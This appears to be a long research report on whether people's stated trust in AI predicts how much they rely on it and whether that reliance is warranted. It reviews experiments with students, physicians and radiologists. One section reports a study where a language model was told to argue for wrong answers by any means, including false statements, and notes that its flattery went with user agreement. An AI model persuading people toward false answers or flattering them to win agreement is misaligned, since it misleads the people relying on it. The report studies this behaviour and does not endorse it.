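Trust may affect whether people check a system's output as well as whether they accept it. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023), a NASA conference paper, combined three experiments that tracked where people looked while working with automation. People with more trust in the automation's performance looked at it less often. Trust in how it worked, or in what its designers meant it to do, showed no such relationship. A survey that combines all three kinds of trust in one score could therefore miss the link between trust in performance and checking.

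In Patton's dissertation, the average correlation between trust and visual monitoring is −0.31, but this average comes from two experiments with 35 and 6 people. In a third experiment, where people had to take an action to reveal extra information before deciding, the correlation was +0.35. Patton suggests that glancing at a display and seeking out information may be different behaviours, because the second takes much more effort.

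In Warren and colleagues' study, participants could open two documents that the AI had used as evidence. People who trusted the AI more were less likely to say they had based their decisions on this evidence (−0.29) and more likely to say they had used the AI's explanations (0.26). Both figures are based on self-reports, but computer records show that 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim and only three people never opened any. The documents were a click away on the same screen, so even people who trusted the AI had little reason not to look.

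### Four comparisons that can disagree

The correlations so far show whether people who trust more rely more. Researchers can also ask whether a person relies more when she trusts more, whether people rely more on the systems they trust more, and whether countries with higher average trust have higher average reliance. A strong relationship in one of these comparisons does not guarantee any relationship in another.

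Suppose three people rate their trust in a chatbot from 0 to 10 each month, and a researcher records the share of its answers they accept.

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | Trust 2, accepts 50% | Trust 3, accepts 60% | Trust 4, accepts 70% |
| Dev | Trust 4, accepts 30% | Trust 5, accepts 40% | Trust 6, accepts 50% |
| Emma | Trust 6, accepts 50% | Trust 7, accepts 60% | Trust 8, accepts 70% |
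| Average | Trust 4, accepts 43% | Trust 5, accepts 53% | Trust 6, accepts 63% |

In any single month, the correlation between trust and acceptance across people is exactly zero. Clara and Emma accept the same share of answers even though Emma's trust is four points higher, and Dev, whose trust is between theirs, accepts a smaller share. Yet each person accepts 10 percentage points more for every point their trust rises, so the correlation over time is 1 for each of them and for the group's average. A researcher who surveyed them once would wrongly conclude that their trust could not help track their reliance. Pooling all nine pairs of numbers gives a correlation of 0.29, which is close to several of the published figures but describes neither the differences between people nor the changes over time.

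The opposite can happen too.

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finn | Trust 4, accepts 30% | Trust 3, accepts 40% | Trust 2, accepts 50% |
| Gita | Trust 6, accepts 50% | Trust 5, accepts 60% | Trust 4, accepts 70% |
| Hugo | Trust 8, accepts 70% | Trust 7, accepts 80% | Trust 6, accepts 90% |
| Average | Trust 6, accepts 50% | Trust 5, accepts 60% | Trust 4, accepts 70% |

In this example, trust and reliance have a correlation of 1 across the three people in every month, but each person's trust falls over time while their reliance rises. This could happen if their employer gave them more work each month and less time to check it. A researcher who saw only the January figures would wrongly expect each person's reliance to fall with their trust.

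### The same person over time

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on changes over time. Sixty people answered science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms, each working through 30 problems under the two-step protocol. After every problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each rating with what the person did on the next problem, counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

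Reliance rose strongly with trust. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Across the three versions of the experiment, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. Trust's correlation with over-reliance ranged from 0.50 to 0.78, and its correlation with under-reliance ranged from −0.90 to −0.74.

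These correlations aren't comparable to the much lower 0.25 in Spillner and colleagues' study. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped all decisions by the trust rating that preceded them, calculated how often people switched at each rating, and correlated those averages with the ratings. Averaging removes most of the unpredictability of individual decisions. Suppose people give every rating from 0 to 10 equally often, and each extra point raises the chance of switching by 2 percentage points, from 30% to 50%. With enough data, the correlation between the 11 ratings and the 11 averages would be 1. The correlation across individual decisions would be only 0.13, because at every rating some people switch and others don't.

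Decisions made at a trust rating of 9 also come disproportionately from people who were trusting throughout, so the correlations combine differences between people with changes within each person. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways to infer a person's trust from the record of their interactions, but none could accurately identify moments of very high or very low trust, which suggests that individual decisions reveal little about trust.

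A smaller study found no relationship. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 US military aviators complete four simulator sessions with automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. Neither the aviators' general trust in technology nor their trust rating after each session predicted how much they used the automation. With only 17 people, the study could have missed a weak or moderate relationship.

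Lee and Moray's work on simulated process plants shows how far comparisons over time and comparisons between people can differ in real data. Their equation for changes over time fitted very closely, but the three correlations between people that Patton lists from their 1992 research are all negative (−0.17 to −0.23). With only 18 people, those correlations could easily be due to chance, but they show no sign of the close relationship found over time.

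### Between systems and between countries

When researchers make a system more reliable, trust and reliance usually both rise. In experiments that varied reliability, Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance. The exact ratio depends on how one compares questionnaire points with counts of actions. If it is roughly right, though, anyone who sees trust fall after a system gets worse and assumes that reliance fell equally will overestimate how much more careful people have become.

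People can also keep following a system they rate badly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that ratings of different assistants mostly matched how much people relied on them, but participants followed one assistant's advice in 61% of final trials after rating its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. When choosing between an AI and a human source, people can even rely more on the one they rate lower. The students Pal and colleagues interviewed rated human experts above AI but turned to AI more.

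There is much less evidence about countries. Within countries, people who trust AI more report using it more. Sun and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between trust and how often people used generative AI. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) reports standardised coefficients of 0.31 for frequency of use and 0.18 for breadth of use among 934 people, after allowing for differences such as age and education. These results compare individuals, so they don't show that more trusting countries use AI more. They also concern self-reported use, not reliance.

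Sun and colleagues found that their trust scale worked similarly in China and the United States, so a difference in scores between the two countries is less likely to come from people understanding the statements differently. But two countries are too few to establish a relationship between average trust and average use. Lee and See cite a study of social trust and internet adoption whose results imply a correlation of at least 0.8 across countries, but it did not concern AI.

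*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025) describes an experiment in several countries in which participants rated their trust in an AI and played a trust game with it for points worth real money. They chose how many points to send the AI, and it decided how many to return. The game measured behaviour, but not reliance on the AI's answers. Participants knew that the AI was trying to maximise its own points, so someone who believed it would answer every factual question correctly could still have sensibly sent it nothing.

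### What a national trend would need

A trend in national trust calls for a comparison over time. If the population stays roughly the same, then approximately:

change in average reliance = b × change in average trust + effect of everything else that changed

Here b is the change in reliance when a person's own trust rises by one point and nothing else changes. Suppose b is 2 percentage points and average trust falls by half a point. That lowers reliance, the share of AI answers people accept, by 1 percentage point. If software companies also make AI answers more convenient, and this raises reliance by 5 percentage points, then reliance rises by 4 percentage points overall even though trust has fallen.

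Correlations across people don't tell us either term on the right-hand side. Srinivasan and Thomason come closest to estimating b, but their participants worked through 30 problems and saw the correct answer after each one. People who use a chatbot for a year bring it many different tasks, often never learn whether an answer was right, and may be using a different model by the end. Even with a good estimate of b, we still wouldn't know the second term.

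The polls do not show how closely trust and reliance go together. Quinnipiac has asked its question about trusting AI's information only twice. Two points always lie on a straight line, so if both trust and use had changed between the polls, their correlation could only be 1 or −1. In the Rutgers surveys, use of AI rose while confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed level, but these questions do not measure trust in AI's answers or reliance on them.

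To make the missing comparison, researchers would have to measure trust and reliance repeatedly over several years, either in the same people or in fresh samples drawn the same way. They would need to give people comparable tasks each time and record how reliable the AI was, since people might rely on it more simply because it had improved. The low correlations between people don't prove that such a study would find no relationship. Clara, Dev and Emma's trust tracked their reliance perfectly over time, even though it would have looked useless as a guide to their reliance in any single month.

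## Whether people follow AI when it is right and not when it is wrong

Even if people who reported more trust in a chatbot always accepted more of its answers, surveys wouldn't show whether this reliance was warranted, because people might accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. In most experiments, people accept right answers more often, but the difference ranges from large to almost nothing. It tends to be larger when people know something about the subject or can check the AI's answers. Finding out the correct answers soon afterward also helps, though mainly by showing people which systems to rely on.

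### Two opposite errors

Researchers first noticed automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A pilot makes an error of *commission* by following a wrong instruction, for example by shutting down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, and an error of *omission* by missing a problem because the automation raised no alarm. An analyst would make an error of omission if she asked a chatbot to list the risks in a contract and didn't notice that it had left out the biggest one. Experiments with AI advice mostly measure errors of commission, presumably because it is easier to plant a wrong answer than to make the AI leave something out.

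Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review that both errors come largely from how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks pays less attention to the one a machine is handling, and may look at evidence that the machine is wrong without taking it in. They concluded that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that training and warnings don't reliably prevent it. If they are right, people can over-rely on a machine without having a high opinion of it, and a survey question about trust could easily miss this.

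In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named the opposite error "algorithm aversion." In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. So experience may not teach people to rely on AI appropriately. Seeing an AI system make mistakes might help people spot its next mistake, or it might just make them accept less of everything it tells them.

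### An AI that argued for wrong answers

For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones and colleagues ran four experiments in which a language model argued for answers the researchers had assigned it. In the first three, students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, such as whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be at the same size. They got about half the questions right, no better than guessing.

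The students then discussed five of the questions with the assistant, typically for a minute or two each, and could change their answers. The instructions warned that the assistant might be wrong. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. Some students received feedback in the form of the correct answer after each conversation.

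The first two experiments used a fifth question that the student was unsure about, and the assistant was right about it half the time. The third used the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant was always wrong. The table shows how many students switched to the assistant's answer.

| Fifth question | Assistant right 4 times out of 4 before | Right 2 times out of 4 | Right 0 times out of 4 |
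|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student sure and right, with feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Student sure and right, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

Students who received feedback relied much more on an assistant that had been right. The assistant's record made no detectable difference to students who received none (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance). These two experiments took place at different times, which might have explained their different results, but Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in a third experiment that assigned students to feedback at random.

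Among students whose assistant had always been right, 67% of those who received feedback over-relied on its first mistake, giving up a right answer for a wrong one, compared with 38% of those who received no feedback. The students were better calibrated because they had learned how good the assistant was on average, but they had not learned to tell when it was wrong (discrimination).

Many of those who switched were still behaving sensibly. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so a confident student was right only about 55% of the time. Suppose she starts with no idea how accurate the assistant is. After seeing it get four questions out of four right, she can reasonably put its chance of being right next time at about 83%. If they then disagree on a two-choice question, exactly one of them is right. Assuming that their errors are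 independent, the chance that it is the assistant is

(0.83 × 0.45) / (0.83 × 0.45 + 0.17 × 0.55) ≈ 80%

Switching is therefore her best choice, and it led her to a wrong answer only because the researchers had picked a question she had answered correctly. The same calculation for an assistant that has been wrong four times gives about 14%, so the 21% who switched to its answer made a real mistake.

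To see how well people could tell when the AI was right, Jones and colleagues combined all the first and last conversations in which the AI's position did not depend on its record. When the AI disagreed with people, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 71% if it was wrong. The difference was about 1 percentage point when people had been 50% sure of their answer beforehand and 17 points when they had been 90% sure. People gave only 21% of their answers with at least 90% confidence.

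When students got no feedback in the third experiment, the assistant persuaded them of right answers 81% of the time and of wrong answers 48% of the time during the first four conversations. Yet in the fifth conversation, an assistant that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that students who resisted wrong answers felt sure enough to keep their own, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

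The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The participants were 263 American adults recruited online, and all of them got feedback. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% switched to the AI's answer and 50% to a human's. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's reliance on AI starts high and falls only when they see evidence of error. Their results mostly support this, but reliance could also rise. In a comparison they added later, in which the AI was equally likely to be right in both conversations, it persuaded 74% of people with no experience of it and 90% of those who had seen it get everything right.

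These percentages don't estimate how often people follow wrong answers in everyday use. The researchers told the model to persuade people by any means, including false statements, and hardly any real chatbot is wrong five times in a row. People also earned nothing extra for being right. The comparison between students with and without feedback is more informative because both groups used the same assistant under the same conditions.

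### What the students' ratings picked up

After the last conversation, students rated the assistant from 1 to 7 on several questions. When they had received feedback, their ratings mostly matched their behaviour. In the second experiment, where nobody received feedback, their ratings did not match their behaviour. Students switched to the assistant's answer about 90% of the time regardless of its record, but when asked how often it had been wrong, they gave an average rating of 3.0 to the assistant that had always been right and 4.0 to the one that had always been wrong.

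The ratings show that some of the students had noticed the assistant's quality but had not acted on it. Their choices alone would have suggested that they had noticed nothing. Surveys can therefore show whether people's opinions reflect how reliable a system is in cases where behaviour alone would not. They can also show what kind of help people need. Those who already suspect that an assistant is often wrong may benefit more from an easy way to check its answers than from another warning about its mistakes.

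However, the evidence for this is limited. Students gave the same average rating to the assistant that had been right half the time as to the one that had always been wrong. In the third experiment, students without feedback rated the assistant that had always been wrong as more deceptive, but their estimates of how often it had erred no longer reflected its record. The students' own behaviour could also explain the ratings. In the earlier conversations, they had switched answers less often when the assistant argued for wrong ones, and they may have remembered disagreeing with it.

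The wording of the question mattered too. Students in the second experiment also rated how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in a real situation, which is closer to a question about trust. These ratings did not differ significantly with the assistant's record. The result therefore supports asking people how often an AI system is wrong more than asking whether they trust it. This is one reason to regret that Stack Overflow dropped accuracy from its question in 2026.

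Surveys are also less useful for predicting reliance if people notice an AI system's errors and keep following its advice anyway, because their more accurate opinion of the system does not make them act more carefully.

### Physicians with partly wrong advice

Physicians know much more about medicine than those students knew about physics, so they ought to be better at spotting bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

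Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with planted errors in their recommendations scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, physicians must have scored about 28 points lower on those. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

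The trial shows that even trained physicians who are free to ignore AI advice can score lower when it is wrong than when it is right. It doesn't show how much of the difference was due to automation bias. In the three altered cases, one group received wrong advice and the other received right advice. Some physicians in the first group may have scored lower only because they lacked useful help, and would have done just as badly without AI. A third group working without AI would have settled this.

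*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compares consultations in which physicians saw a wrong AI suggestion with consultations in which the wrong suggestion was hidden. Physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of the 51 consultations where they saw its suggestion (57%). They also did so in 19 of the 47 where it was hidden (40%), presumably because the cases misled them and the AI in the same way. Seeing the suggestion may therefore explain only about 17 of the 57 percentage points, and a difference of that size could be due to chance in a study this small. Counting all 29 as automation bias would probably greatly exaggerate the bias.

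The two-step protocol deals with this problem. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used it with 46 physicians in dermatology, who each answered 16 questions. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with passages it had cited from medical texts. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could change their own. Nobody told them whether the AI was right.

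The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answers. They switched to the AI's answer 64% of the time when they had been wrong and it was right, and gave up their own answer 35% of the time when they had been right and it was wrong. So they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well enough to do better than the AI. Going by the published counts, the AI was right in 644 of the 736 cases, so the physicians would have scored 87.5% if they had accepted every answer.

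Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether the way an AI presents its advice affects radiologists' diagnoses. They had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 patients from a short description and scans. Three groups, assigned at random, received advice from GPT-4, and a fourth worked alone. One group received a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, and the third a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The table compares the radiologists' behaviour with the results of the other studies.

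| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| People talking to an AI (Jones and colleagues) | 81% | 71% |
| Dermatology, with cited passages (Chanda and colleagues) | 64% | 35% |
| Radiology, diagnosis only (Spitzer and colleagues) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Radiology, ranked list (Spitzer and colleagues) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Radiology, step-by-step reasoning (Spitzer and colleagues) | 91–94% | 30% |

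(The ranges for radiologists depend on whether the AI's explanation was right. Their figures count every diagnosis that matched the AI's top suggestion, including those they would have reached alone, while the first two rows count only people who had first given a different answer.)

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The other two formats, a diagnosis without reasoning and a ranked list of five diagnoses, brought no significant improvement. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists notice the AI's mistakes. The table only partly supports this, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw only a diagnosis. The ranked list differed more from the other two formats. The researchers suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so physicians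 stop thinking of others, which would be an error of omission.

The formats can't be compared exactly because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each. It was wrong about five of the 20 patients when it gave only one diagnosis, seven when it ranked five diagnoses, and four when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at patients for whom GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

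Radiologists in the three groups found the AI about equally helpful, even though those with the ranked list seem to have followed far more of its mistakes. A survey of how helpful they found it would have missed this difference. But in the study by Jones and colleagues, the students' ratings contained information that their choices did not, so neither ratings nor behaviour can simply replace the other.

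### Clues that take the place of checking

People who can't judge an answer on its merits have to rely on other cues, such as its length. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, longer explanations raised readers' confidence without being more accurate. Readers expected more right answers than the model's internal confidence implied, and they were worse than the model at telling which answers were right. The model's internal calculations therefore contained information about its mistakes that its ordinary wording did not convey.

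Citations are a better clue than length to whether an AI's answer is right, so they may be more dangerous when they mislead. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the AI correctly answered 93% of the questions where most physicians thought that at least one cited passage supported its answer, and 66% of the others. Physicians reasonably took this support into account.

| | Gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong |
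|---|---|---|
| Saw a supporting citation | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Saw no supporting citation | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When physicians thought a citation supported the AI's answer, they were almost as likely to follow it when it was wrong as when it was right. Many of the cited passages probably discussed the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer. The right-hand column includes only 48 decisions, though, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, so physicians who were already inclined to accept an answer may have judged its sources more generously.

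Explanations can have a similar effect. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI had extracted from articles about conservation. On average, 30% of these facts were wrong. One group was given the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third an explanation written by a language model. People with the three paragraphs judged the facts about as accurately as those with the full article, and faster. Those with the explanation were also fast, but they trusted the AI too much and missed more of its errors. A trust questionnaire would have shown higher trust in this group, matching their greater reliance on the AI, even though that extra reliance was unwarranted.

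Explanations from a language model aren't always harmful, since step-by-step reasoning from one seemed to help radiologists. The results probably differ because Irons and colleagues asked the model to justify each answer and chose unfamiliar topics so that people couldn't fall back on their own knowledge. A radiologist can check each step of an argument against the scan and years of training, while someone who has never heard of a study of Scottish grouse has only the explanation to go on.

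Flattery may be another misleading clue. In the conversations Jones and colleagues analysed, people were more likely to end up agreeing with the AI if its first message complimented their intelligence or reasoning. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement. Flattery has no obvious connection with whether the AI is right, and GPT-5 flattered people much less than the older GPT-4.5 did.

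### When people can tell the difference

Feedback works best when it is quick and clear, as it was in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. A developer who runs code may see within seconds that it fails. Someone who takes a chatbot's career advice may wait years for the result and still not know whether the advice caused it. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, which makes mistakes harder to notice without being told.

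Even quick feedback doesn't guarantee that people can tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study received feedback after every case and still accepted some of the AI's wrong diagnoses. At least in these experiments, feedback does reliably help people work out which systems they should generally rely on.

People need some knowledge of their own to judge a single answer from an AI. The clearest example is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the system a good record. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

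| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. As in the Pakistani trial, the difference between the columns combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of right advice. The AI's error rate was also high, which presumably gave alert radiologists more reason to be suspicious than a real product would.

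Jones and colleagues found that people were more accurate in subjects they said they had studied, but no better at resisting the AI's arguments in those subjects. Being confident in an answer that was right did protect them, and people who liked to think hard about problems were also somewhat harder to persuade. Self-rated expertise may therefore not be enough for surveys to predict who will rely on AI appropriately.

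Experts can also reject AI advice too often. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* tested an AI that reads ear images, not a language model. When it disagreed with their first diagnosis, professors accepted its recommendation 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior ones. Clinicians' final diagnoses were right 96% of the time when they accepted the recommendation, but only 32% of the time when they rejected it. Professors did somewhat better than this when they rejected it, but were still right in only 11 of 26 cases. The AI may also have misread some of the images that the professors got wrong, but the professors' extra scepticism doesn't seem to have helped them.

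In the same study, clinicians gave up 46 right diagnoses after seeing the AI's output. In 33 of those cases the AI had agreed with their original diagnosis, so those errors cannot be counted as cases of following its recommendation.

The people who are worst at judging AI advice can gain the most from it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the accuracy of less-experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased answers removed much of that benefit. Telling junior physicians to rely on AI less would protect them from some of its mistakes but also deprive them of much of its help, so it would be better to give them advice they can check.

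How easily people can check an AI's answers depends on the task and on what the AI shows them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its answers become harder to verify. Extra information doesn't always make checking easier. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians cited by *From model failure to system harm*, systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and pictures meant to explain the AI's decisions gave no significant protection. The three paragraphs that Irons and colleagues showed people worked better, probably because they came from the source and readers could compare them with the AI's answer.

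An analyst who gets a spreadsheet formula from a chatbot can test it, so she is well placed to tell whether it is right. She can't test the chatbot's figure for the size of the Danish furniture market in the same way, and she may never find out if it is wrong. She would give the same answer to a survey question about trusting AI in both cases. A pollster could learn more about whether her reliance is warranted by asking how she would know if the chatbot had made a mistake.

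## Whether falling trust means better or worse calibration

When people's reported trust in AI falls, they may have stopped overestimating it or started underestimating it. A trust poll can't show which, because it doesn't directly measure how reliable people think AI is or how reliable it is. Tests of everyday answers suggest that chatbots and AI search summaries made fewer errors in 2025 and 2026 than before, though progress on news was less clear. Low trust is therefore probably becoming too low for ordinary factual questions, while many people still trusted AI too much on the news in 2025.

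### Two readings of a fall in trust

On the first reading, people trusted AI too much at first, then noticed its errors and adjusted. Some evidence supports each step. Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of older models, and Jones and colleagues found that reliance started high and fell when people saw evidence of errors. In a May 2025 survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 81% of 1,000 Americans who used AI at least once a month said a chatbot had given them inaccurate information in the previous 30 days. Some ChatGPT users interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they had expected high accuracy at first and grew cautious after noticing errors. If most people followed the same path, falling trust in polls reflects better calibration, and a campaign to restore trust would do harm.

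On the second reading, AI systems improved but people did not update their opinions of them. Someone who caught a chatbot inventing references in 2023 and stopped using it never sees the newer versions do better. Heavy users' opinions may lag for a different reason. Suppose a woman asks 10 questions a month when a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, and 100 a month when it is wrong 5% of the time. She now sees five errors a month instead of two, although each answer is only a quarter as likely to be wrong. If she remembers the errors and forgets the correct answers, her trust will fall as the chatbot improves.

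Low expectations can cost people good answers. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment on when people check a chatbot, participants who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were much more likely to reject its correct answers. Those who trusted chatbots more were more likely to accept them. (This chatbot was wrong half the time, so the same trust may well have hurt them on the other questions.)

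Falling trust can mean better calibration at one time and worse calibration at another, even for the same person. She might rightly lose trust in a chatbot in 2024 but by 2026 reject answers she should accept.

### What the trend leaves open

Suppose users once thought a tool was right 85% of the time and now think it is right 75% of the time. A survey would record the same fall in trust whether or not the tool's accuracy had changed. If its accuracy was 70% throughout, their overestimate shrank from 15 points to 5, which is an improvement. If its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, they went from overestimating it by 15 points to underestimating it by 15.

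The table shows how the fall in trust affects calibration for other values of the tool's accuracy at the second poll. A plus sign means people overestimate that accuracy.

| Accuracy at the second poll | Error if belief falls to 75% | Error if belief stays at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +15 | +25 |
| 70% | +5 | +15 |
| 80% | −5 | +5 |
| 85% | −10 | 0 |
| 90% | −15 | −5 |

Since the error began at 15 points, calibration improves over time if the later accuracy is between 60% and 90%. But the fall in belief from 85% to 75% helps only if the later accuracy is below 80%, the midpoint. If the later accuracy is 85%, people are off by 10 points instead of the original 15, but they would have been exactly right if they hadn't changed their minds. Evidence that calibration improved while trust fell would therefore not show that the fall in trust helped.

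Calibration can also change when trust doesn't. If people keep thinking a tool is right 75% of the time while its accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, they go from overestimating its accuracy by 5 points to underestimating it by 15. This matters because it is unclear how far trust has fallen, if at all. Quinnipiac's figure for Americans barely moved, and the drop among developers may come from a change in who answered. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the share of people worldwide who think AI products do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while trust declined noticeably in some countries.

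How much accuracy an analyst loses by misjudging a chatbot depends partly on how accurate her alternative is. Suppose she could get her market figure from another source that is right 80% of the time. If she thinks the chatbot is right 85% of the time and it is really right 70% of the time, she uses it and loses 10 points of accuracy. If she thinks it is right 75% of the time and it is really right 90% of the time, she uses the other source and again loses 10 points. But if the other source were right only half the time, she would choose the chatbot in both cases, and neither mistake would reduce her accuracy.

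### Who answers and what they mean by AI

Average trust can fall without anyone losing trust. Suppose 60 people use a tool in the first year, and all of them think it is right 85% of the time. In the second year they still think so, but 40 new users join who think it is right 60% of the time. The average estimate drops to 75%, since (60 × 85 + 40 × 60) / 100 = 75.

This can make calibration look much better than it is. If the tool is right 70% of the time, the error in the average belief shrinks from 15 points to 5. But the old users still overestimate the tool's accuracy by 15 points and the new ones underestimate it by 10, so individuals are off by 13 points on average.

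AI has certainly been gaining new users. The Reuters Institute's yearly international survey found that 7% of people used AI assistants for news in 2025, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) puts the 2026 figure at 10%. If the two surveys are comparable, at least three in ten of the 2026 users were new. Surveys limited to AI users are especially prone to this problem. Warren, Eser and colleagues turned away 1,586 people for using AI less than once a month, nearly half of the roughly 3,300 who began the survey. Many of them have probably become regular users since and would qualify if the survey were repeated.

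We don't know whether newcomers are more sceptical than people who started earlier. It is plausible, since enthusiasts tend to try things first, but newcomers might instead trust AI more because they have no experience of its mistakes. Pollsters could find out by interviewing the same people every year.

Respondents may also change what they take "AI" to mean. Suppose a man thinks chatbots are right 85% of the time and the AI summaries above search results are right 65% of the time. Asked about AI in 2024, he thinks only of chatbots and answers 85%. Two years later he thinks of both equally and answers 75%, although his opinion of each product hasn't changed. Stack Overflow changed the meaning of its question in 2026 by adding "AI agents" to it.

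Such a shift matters if the products differ in reliability, and they seem to. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on falsehoods that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. Someone whose idea of AI now includes these summaries may have good reason to report less trust, even if chatbots have become more accurate.

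People also give better tools harder work. Suppose a chatbot is right on 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and a developer uses it for nine easy tasks for every hard one. Its answers are right 90.5% of the time. A new version is right on 98% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones, and she starts giving it equal numbers of both. Its answers are then right only 84% of the time. She would be correct to report that the tool is wrong more often, even though it has improved on both kinds of task.

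Finally, trust can change for reasons unrelated to accuracy, as it seems to have done when Democrats and Republicans swapped places. Both readings of falling trust depend on the assumption that people are judging how good AI's answers are, which is wrong for some questions.

### Everyday errors and hard benchmarks

Results on hard tests are weak evidence of how often people meet errors in daily use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can find its way through unfamiliar environments. That is a remarkable advance, but it doesn't measure how often the model gets opening hours or a tax deadline wrong.

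In health, for example, two tests show very different amounts of improvement. On HealthBench Professional, which is built around clinicians' work, GPT-5 scored 46.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (a report on the model's tests). GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7, according to its own system card. On the general HealthBench, the three models scored 57.7, 57.0 and 58.3, respectively. Neither test's scores are percentages of correct answers. Answers to ordinary health questions may have barely improved since 2025, or the general test may no longer detect improvement, since OpenAI thinks the best models are close to the highest score it can meaningfully measure.

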